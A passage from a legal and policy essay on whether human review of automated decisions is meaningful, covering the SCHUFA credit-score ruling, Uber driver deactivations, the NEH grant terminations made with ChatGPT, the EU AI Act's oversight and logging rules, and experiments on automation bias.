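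In decision 2025-878 DC of April 24, 2025, the Council struck down a provision in a transport security law that would have extended the experiment to 2027. It found the provision too loosely connected to the original bill. Because it ruled on this procedural ground, the Council did not need to consider whether operators had been checking the alerts.

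## Rulings outside policing that test whether review is real

France's Constitutional Council upheld the camera experiment without any evidence of how operators treat alerts. Few police rulings examine what a reviewer did with a particular result. Judges have come closer to examining this in disputes about a bank loan, ride-hailing drivers' accounts and canceled research grants. Each ruling has its own legal ground, which limits how far a lawyer could use it against the police.

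### A credit score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. After a bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ, a court in Wiesbaden had to decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, applied to the score. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it did not, because any harm came from the bank's independent decision.

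In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two reasons. First, the Wiesbaden court had reported that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would have left a gap in protection, because OQ could not have claimed from SCHUFA the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR gives people in an automated decision.

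As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the agency as well as the lender must therefore comply with Article 22. This didn't mean SCHUFA had broken the law, because the Wiesbaden court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception.

The Court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not at how carefully the bank's staff worked. A loan officer might read every application closely but still agree with the score each time and refuse everyone who scored badly. That review would be more than nominal, but the bank would arguably still be drawing strongly on the score. A claimant who relies on the SCHUFA reasoning may therefore not need to prove that anyone was careless.

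### Would the reasoning cover a police risk score?

HART's scores help custody officers in Durham decide who can enter a rehabilitation program. If officers using such a tool turned away 97 of every 100 people it rated as high risk, the score would settle the outcome about as reliably as a low SCHUFA score did. If they turned away only 70, the argument that the score settles the outcome would be much weaker. "Almost all cases" is the best guide to the threshold, since it describes the facts the Court relied on.

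"Decision" would naturally have the same meaning in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the parallel rule for police. But not every use of a score affects someone enough for Article 11 to apply. Exclusion from a program that replaces prosecution probably does, while a few extra patrols on someone's street might not.

The argument about a gap in protection is harder to transfer to policing. The Directive's right of access doesn't include the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision, so treating a police score as a decision would not give the person that information. The police would need a law that authorizes the automated decision and provides a right to human intervention. A legislature could pass such a law and let the scoring continue.

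The setting also differs, because SCHUFA calculated the score and a separate bank used it, whereas Durham's police helped build HART and also act on it. Someone who objects to a HART score can complain to one body about both steps, so there is less need to shift responsibility back to whoever made the score. Spain's VioGén is a closer parallel when a judge relies on a score supplied by the police, as happened before the killing near Seville.

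On balance, the reasoning should carry over where figures show that officers or judges almost always follow a score. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a similarly broad view on the day of the ruling, saying that AI systems that prepare decisions are like credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. But the Court was interpreting the GDPR, and a police force could fairly argue that the Directive gives member states more room.

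### Uber's human reviewers

On April 4, 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a group of GDPR cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola Cabs. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts because it concluded they had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, the drivers lost significant income and there was no personal contact. They asked Uber for information about their personal data.

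Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because its staff had reviewed the algorithms' decisions, which meant the decisions were not solely automated. The lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that on the facts the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. It also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the algorithms' decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

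The two courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber's reviewers. The appeal ruling rested on Uber's evidence, so another company with better evidence could win. The ruling is useful for police cases because the judges did not treat a person's involvement as enough to settle the question.

The lack of contact with drivers seems particularly important in a fraud case, because fraud depends on what the driver meant to do. An officer in Aventura could see on video that a car had turned on red, and talking to the driver would seldom have changed that. But an odd pattern of trips might have an innocent explanation that is not in the company's data, so a reviewer who never asks the driver has little to check the software's flag against. The same is true of many police hits, including a suspicious travel booking.

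In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023), Uber had failed to comply with a court order. The penalty was for that failure, so the amount does not show what a court would impose for symbolic review.

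### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The most detailed account of a failed human check comes from a New York case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on May 7, 2026.

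Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting office, ran the selection. Neither had any experience with grants. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH's staff had already rated the grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects, and Fox used ChatGPT to look for more DEI-related grants among those rated "N/A". He pasted in each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and be shorter than 120 characters.

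Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an exhibition about whaling, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists he used to choose grants for termination.

ChatGPT selected only some of the grants. McMahon counted 1,057 that the government ended because of a DEI label, and NEH staff applied some of those labels. The government ended the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them.

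Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that he then made up his own mind. McMahon found no evidence of "any meaningful review". Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. In Aventura, by comparison, the police rejected at least 1,500 of the vendor's images a month.

A second person might have caught the mistakes. Congress gave authority over NEH's grants to its chair, but nobody had told the acting chair, Michael McDonald, about ChatGPT. He still objected, writing to Fox on April 1 that a project should keep its funding if the stated rationale showed no link to DEI, though he added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and DOGE sent the termination letters with McDonald's typed signature.

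McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon called his signature "a fig leaf" and did not believe his testimony, because it conflicted with his own email and he could not explain why some grants had been kept.

The two men failed as reviewers for different reasons. Fox had the power to reject ChatGPT's answers but apparently never used it. McDonald looked at the results and saw that some made no sense, but he had no power to stop them. An audit that checked only whether someone had read the output would have missed McDonald's lack of power.

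### What McMahon decided

McMahon gave three reasons for ruling against the government:

- **Free speech.** The government ended grants because of the views they seemed to express, or because it associated them with the Biden administration. Both violated the First Amendment.
- **Equal protection.** Officials used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick out grants, which violated the Fifth Amendment. Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and many of ChatGPT's explanations pointed to the race or sex of a project's subjects.
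- **No statutory authority.** DOGE made the decisions, although Congress had given it no power over NEH's grants.

None of these amounts to a general rule on how closely people must supervise AI. If Fox had read every application carefully and then ended the same grants for the same reasons, he would still have lost on all three grounds. If McDonald had typed the prompts and freely made the decisions himself, only the objection to DOGE's authority would have disappeared. Companies that sell oversight software have no basis for presenting the case as a new legal standard.

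The missing review mattered mainly because the government's lawyers suggested, in one defense, that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials who adopt its classifications make them the government's own. A police department that used a discriminatory list to arrest people should expect the same answer if it blamed the software. This principle settles who is responsible for the output, but not how thoroughly someone must check it.

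The plaintiffs had also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. That claim could have led to a ruling on whether a one-line question to a chatbot is enough basis for an official decision. McMahon did not rule on it, because the plaintiffs had already won and it was unclear whether her court had jurisdiction over such claims.

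Her ruling does not bind other judges. The lead plaintiff has an appeal before the federal Second Circuit, but it concerns claims about the closing of NEH offices and programs, which McMahon dismissed in 2025, so the decision might not affect her findings about ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave May 29, 2026, as the date for oral argument.

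### Who had to prove that someone had checked

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts, so it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about low scores and did not have to weigh evidence about the bank's staff. Someone who challenges a police score would first need a similar finding from a national court, and the police would normally hold the figures. VioGén is unusual because Spanish officials have themselves said how often officers keep the score.

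In Amsterdam, Uber argued that human review took its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and it lost because the judges were not persuaded. In practice, the company bore the risk of weak evidence. That fits the GDPR, which requires data controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance with its basic principles. Article 4 of the Law Enforcement Directive imposes a similar duty. National courts set their own rules of evidence, but a European police force that says an officer reviewed a hit should probably expect to have to show it.

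The plaintiffs in the NEH case wanted judgment without a trial, so they first had to show that the important facts were not in real dispute. They did this with emails, spreadsheets and Fox's own testimony. The government then had to produce its own evidence, and it had no example of Fox overruling ChatGPT.

American courts have sometimes ruled for the authorities despite such a gap. In Oldsmar, the court upheld Tammy Vo Trinh's ticket because of how the camera program generally worked. In Detroit, nobody had explained how an investigator chose Porcha Woodruff from the software's candidates, but she still lost because she had to prove that the officer was at least reckless.

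The NEH plaintiffs also got court-ordered disclosure, which few suspects or drivers contesting a $50 speeding ticket are likely to get. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and presented them as the complete record. After McMahon ordered it to add what was missing and allowed the plaintiffs to question officials under oath, it produced about 3,700 more. Without that order, the plaintiffs would have had little besides termination letters signed in McDonald's name.

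## What counts as authority, and what must be recorded

Michael McDonald had legal authority over the NEH's grants but could not stop the terminations. Justin Fox could have overruled ChatGPT, but the government had no example of him doing so. An agency that wants to defend a human review therefore has to prove that the reviewer had the power to decide and used it. No ruling or statute appears to call this combination "documented authority", and few texts deal with both requirements.

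The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) comes closest to specifying what authority a reviewer needs and what must be recorded. It calls for a job description that explicitly allows the reviewer to override the system, a record of every override, regular audits of decision logs, and evidence that traces each decision to its grounds. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, wrote the checklist as a self-assessment tool for those institutions and not as a test of legal compliance, so drivers in the EU or US could not enforce it.

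### Power to change the decision

European regulators still rely on the 2017 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, which the European Data Protection Board later replaced. Under the guidelines, an organization cannot avoid the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Whoever oversees the decision must have "the authority and competence to change" it and must consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that many decisions people think of as automated involve some human participation, which must be active and able to affect the outcome.

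Under that standard, McDonald would have failed on authority, and Fox on competence and on the data.

The guidelines are weaker on records. They state that an organization should use its data protection impact assessment, a written study of a system's risks, to record how much people are involved in decisions and at what stage. That record would show how a camera office is supposed to work, but not who approved a particular ticket.

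A 2020 Washington State law that covers only face recognition defines "meaningful human review" as review by one or more trained people "who have the authority to alter the decision under review". The Washington State Legislature's *Meaningful human review* (2020) requires state and local agencies to provide such review when they use face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions in criminal justice. The section was still in the state's code in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Meaningful human review* (2026).

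Washington State's *RCW 43.386.060* (2020) requires periodic training on what the software can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its output, and the review requirement itself. Neither the definition nor the training section mentions how long a review should take, what evidence the reviewer must see, or whether anyone must record the reasons. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human reviewers at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that human oversight by itself "doesn't provide you any guarantees", because time and training strongly affect how many mistakes people catch (*Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*).

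Washington's definition might have changed little in Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit. The investigator who picked her and the two colleagues who approved the choice would apparently satisfy it if all three had the required training and the power to reject the match, even if the colleagues only glanced at the photographs. The definition would help more with the timing of a review. A check at the detention center would not have counted, because Officer Oliver had no authority to cancel the warrant.

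US federal agencies follow separate rules under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, and many law enforcement uses are presumed to qualify. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including trained operators, suitable human oversight and a way for affected people to seek timely human review. The "principal basis" test makes it harder for agencies to avoid the rules by having an official sign the decision, since the output can still be its main basis. But the memorandum lets agencies decide what oversight is suitable, allows waivers and does not cover city police or camera programs.

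### Power in practice

The most practical guidance so far comes from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whose *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final version after a public consultation. The guidance covers Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive as well as Article 22 of the GDPR, so it is relevant to police. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final text calls for reviewers to have genuine authority to override the system and manageable workloads. It also calls for documented policies and monitoring of how often reviewers disagree with the output.

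The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains why formal authority is not enough. In one of its examples, a monitoring program emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager formally has the final say and sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system.

A reviewer also needs time. The draft gives no ideal number of minutes because the right amount depends on the decision. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an infraction. Baltimore's nine seconds per ticket might have been enough to check whether a plate was legible, but its officers had to find probable cause. Under the EDPS checklist, employers would set a maximum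 workload for each shift and keep reviewers free of other tasks while they review.

Giving reviewers the information they need is harder than giving them time. The Dutch draft suggests that reviewers should be able to get information the algorithm did not use, and to contact the person concerned if necessary. It gives the example of a blank address field that looks suspicious until the reviewer learns that the person has a protected address. Officers who review speeding tickets have no other source for the car's speed, so extra time would not help them check it.

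Fear of punishment can also stop reviewers from using a power they undisputedly have. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Staff could change the result. But their handbook said the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves, according to research that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites. Staff seldom made changes, though the recording may not be the only reason. As the EDPS notes, heavy workloads and poor training also discouraged them, and some local managers prohibited overrides.

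In the Polish case, keeping records seems to have made the review worse, probably because staff had to explain only their disagreements. Suppose a camera officer can approve an image with one click but must spend two minutes explaining each rejection. An officer who finds 60 faulty images in a shift would spend two hours explaining them, and might start approving doubtful images instead. Requiring the same short explanation for approvals and rejections would remove that incentive. A department could also keep routine checks of the records separate from discipline, while still acting against officers who approve images without opening them.

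### The Dutch tax office

The Dutch regulator has applied its guidance to a large public body, though not a police force. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) concerns the tax office, which was using more than 100 software tools to choose cases for extra attention. The office reported human involvement for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 percent, and did not know whether there was any for a few others.

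The regulator did not accept the first figure as proof of meaningful review. It told the office to check whether staff could consider individual circumstances, broadly understood how the tool selected cases, and would go against it when necessary. It also warned that time pressure or an unclear system can make a decision count as solely automated even when a person reviews it.

In earlier advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that agencies do not need a specific law to let software select cases if they deal with the risk of discrimination and a person then assesses each case meaningfully. If that assessment turns out to be nominal, the agency may need new legislation to keep using the software.

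The tax office had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than 10 percent of the tools, although EU guidelines expect an organization to describe its human involvement in that assessment. For almost 15 percent of the tools, nobody had recorded how the office chose its selection criteria. The regulator responded that an agency cannot demonstrate what it has not recorded. It was writing about the criteria, but the same duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR makes an unrecorded review difficult to defend.

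### The AI Act's ban on some crime predictions

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban, in Article 5(1)(d), has applied since February 2, 2025. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

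In the AI Act, "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, whereas in the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive it refers to whether a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. A prohibited risk score therefore remains unlawful even if an officer reads it carefully before signing it. But a detective who already has a suspect's fingerprint from a burglary may use software to help assess the suspect's involvement, because the fingerprint links that person to a crime.

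A European police force that copied Pasco County's list would have trouble complying with this article if its software flagged residents only from their personal histories. Pasco deputies visited people without evidence of a specific crime, so the exception for supporting a human assessment would not help. The force might answer that its analysts had also used intelligence reports. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices require any such additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines don't bind courts, but citing "unspecified intelligence" would be a weak defense under them. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, like the one that sent officers to Creighton Court in *Curry*.

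HART would be harder to classify if an EU country used it. Officers apply it to people already in custody, and there may be solid evidence that those people committed a crime. But HART predicts what they will do later, and evidence that someone committed one burglary does not directly establish that they will commit another.

### Reviewers under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the police force or other body using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. This requirement is close to the 2017 guidelines, but it is legally binding.

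Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a database match for a face from a security video, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" could be important because the EDPS distinguishes review in sequence, where the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, from review in parallel, where neither knows the other's answer. Woodruff's reviewers worked in sequence. If they had worked in parallel, each would have had to compare the image with the candidates, and if they had chosen different women, police would have known that the match was doubtful.

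Police may not have to follow this rule, however. The Act lifts it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature could therefore remove the second check in policing, where a false match can put someone in jail. Detroit's settlement also requires more than one examiner but has no such exception.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for policing and the Act's other listed uses until December 2, 2027. They did not postpone the ban on crime predictions. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many older high-risk systems comply.

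The Act's high-risk list includes tools that estimate a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, and tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén estimates the risk of becoming a victim, but it may not count as AI under the Act if it only adds up points using rules that people wrote.

Ordinary traffic cameras are probably not high-risk, because nothing on the list clearly fits a radar that measures speed or software that reads a plate so that the city can fine the owner. The list covers road traffic only for AI that serves as a safety component, such as software that controls signals. A city that used face recognition to identify drivers could come under the biometric rules. For most camera fines in Europe, though, the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive will remain the main source of any right to a human reviewer, even after 2027.

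### What the logs must contain

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must include when each search started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A defense lawyer could use the log to find out who confirmed a match and question them, but the log does not have to include the reasons for believing the match.

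Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive already requires European police systems to log when someone consults or discloses personal data. The log must make it possible to establish the justification and, as far as possible, who did it. The justification concerns the reason for opening the file, so an entry such as "burglary investigation" would explain why a detective searched for a face, but not why they accepted the third candidate and rejected the first two.

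Under either law, someone would have had to check the timestamps to discover how fast the Baltimore officers worked. The EDPS suggests that auditors examine a sample of decision logs, perhaps 10 percent, that includes both positive and negative outcomes.

### One camera ticket, field by field

A good record for a single ticket can be short. In the hypothetical example below, an officer in a Florida city reviews a red light camera image. The last column lists the closest supporting source for each field. European texts appear there only as models because they do not apply in Florida.

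| Field | Example entry | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Officer 2217, personal login | *Jimenez*: an identified officer is responsible |
| Power | May accept or reject; appointed traffic infraction enforcement officer on March 3 | Florida's camera act; EDPS checklist: override power in the job description |
| Training | Traffic enforcement course completed in February | Florida's camera act; Hesse's training rules |
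| Vendor's result | Forwarded: front tires behind stop line when light was red | *Jimenez*: vendor sorts under the city's guidelines |
| Evidence opened | Two photographs; full 12-second video | EU guidelines: consider all relevant data; Virginia's law: certificate "based upon inspection" |
| Findings | Car crossed line on red; plate matches registration; nobody directing traffic | Florida Supreme Court: probable cause is not for the vendor to decide |
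| Not checked | Length of yellow light | No direct support |
| Decision and reason | Accepted: violation visible and no exception applies | EDPS checklist: decisions traceable to their grounds; EU passenger data ruling: documented review; German ruling: written reasons, though for the choice of data |
| Time | 10:14:05 to 10:15:20; 61st case of the shift | EDPS checklist: workload quota |
| Later result | Driver contested; citation upheld | California's count of notices overturned on appeal |

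The table combines rules that different courts and regulators developed for different purposes. No law requires all of them for a camera ticket, and the Florida Supreme Court's 2018 ruling did not require written reasons.

The "not checked" field has the least legal support but may be the most useful to a driver. For a speeding ticket, it would read "radar accuracy; relied on calibration of May 12". A driver contesting the ticket would then know that the officer's approval adds nothing to the evidence of speed, and could ask for the calibration certificate.

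Timestamps can show that a review was too short, since nobody can watch a twelve-second video at normal speed in nine seconds. The specific findings help show what the officer looked at, because an officer who never opened the video would have to guess whether someone was directing traffic.

Software could fill in most of the fields from the login and the vendor's file. If the rest took 30 seconds per case, an officer with 90 citations a day, roughly San Francisco's number, would spend an extra 45 minutes a day on them. That is a real burden, but a small one for a program that fines thousands of drivers a month.

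Privacy rules need not prevent a city from keeping a record of rejected images. A California city must destroy the photographs on time, but it could still keep a count of rejections by reason, such as 40 unreadable plates and 12 emergency vehicles, without keeping any plate numbers or pictures.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, doubts that rules like these can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two main objections. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and they often follow bad advice or override good advice. Second, requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected and then blame the reviewer when something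 goes wrong.

Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

The first objection is strongest for predictions such as HART's, because an officer often will not learn for years whether a prediction was right. The high rejection rates in Aventura and in air passenger screening suggest that people will often reject software's output when they have something to check it against and are allowed to reject it.

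The second objection applies strongly to the air passenger ruling, because the Court of Justice relied on human checks without asking for evidence that they caught the errors.

### The EDPS's reply and the experiments

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It rejects the assumptions that reviewers always have real authority, that they know what to do, and that their presence makes up for a defective system. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organizations to presume that the process is automated and protect people accordingly. It offered this as design advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

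The EDPS nevertheless leaves room for effective human oversight and, drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), sets four conditions for it. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is unusual, since legal definitions of review rarely mention motives. The EDPS illustrates this condition with Robodebt, an Australian program that matched welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to validate the notices and could in theory stop them, but management set targets that rewarded the number of notices issued.

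An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, supports the concern about motives. It involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received AI recommendations and others did not, and only one of the two AI systems used was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Police officers have different employers and training, so the result may not apply to them. But an officer who knows that the city depends on camera revenue faces a similar pressure, even if the vendor earns nothing per ticket.

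Expertise does not solve the problem either. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Washington's requirement of training and authority would not have prevented this, because the radiologists had both. The EDPS also cites research in which people who encountered a system's failures during training relied on it less. Face recognition training should therefore probably include real false matches as well as a lecture on the software's limits.

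Explanations can also make decisions worse. In another experiment, 220 clinicians received recommendations for antidepressant treatment, and they chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A reviewer of passenger data therefore needs reasons that can be checked against the booking, since a plausible sentence about "unusual behavior" may only make a wrong hit more convincing.

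The EDPS and the Court of Justice seem to disagree about how error-prone a system can be before human review is no longer an adequate safeguard. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not be used until its makers have fixed it. A passenger screening system with five wrong hits out of every six appears to fail that test. Its defenders could reply that the software only suggests people for review, so reviewers are expected to reject most of its hits. That is reasonable if reviewers catch nearly all the errors, but the rejection rate alone can't show whether they do.

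Airport security tests its screeners by sometimes displaying a fictional weapon in the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft suggests similar "mystery shopping", in which an organization deliberately feeds reviewers misleading data. A camera office with 5,000 images a month could add 50 with a known fault, such as a plate that doesn't match the registration. If an officer approved any of them, the office would cancel them before notices went out. An officer who approved everything would miss all 50. The test would add 1 percent to the workload and give the city the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on a human reviewer.
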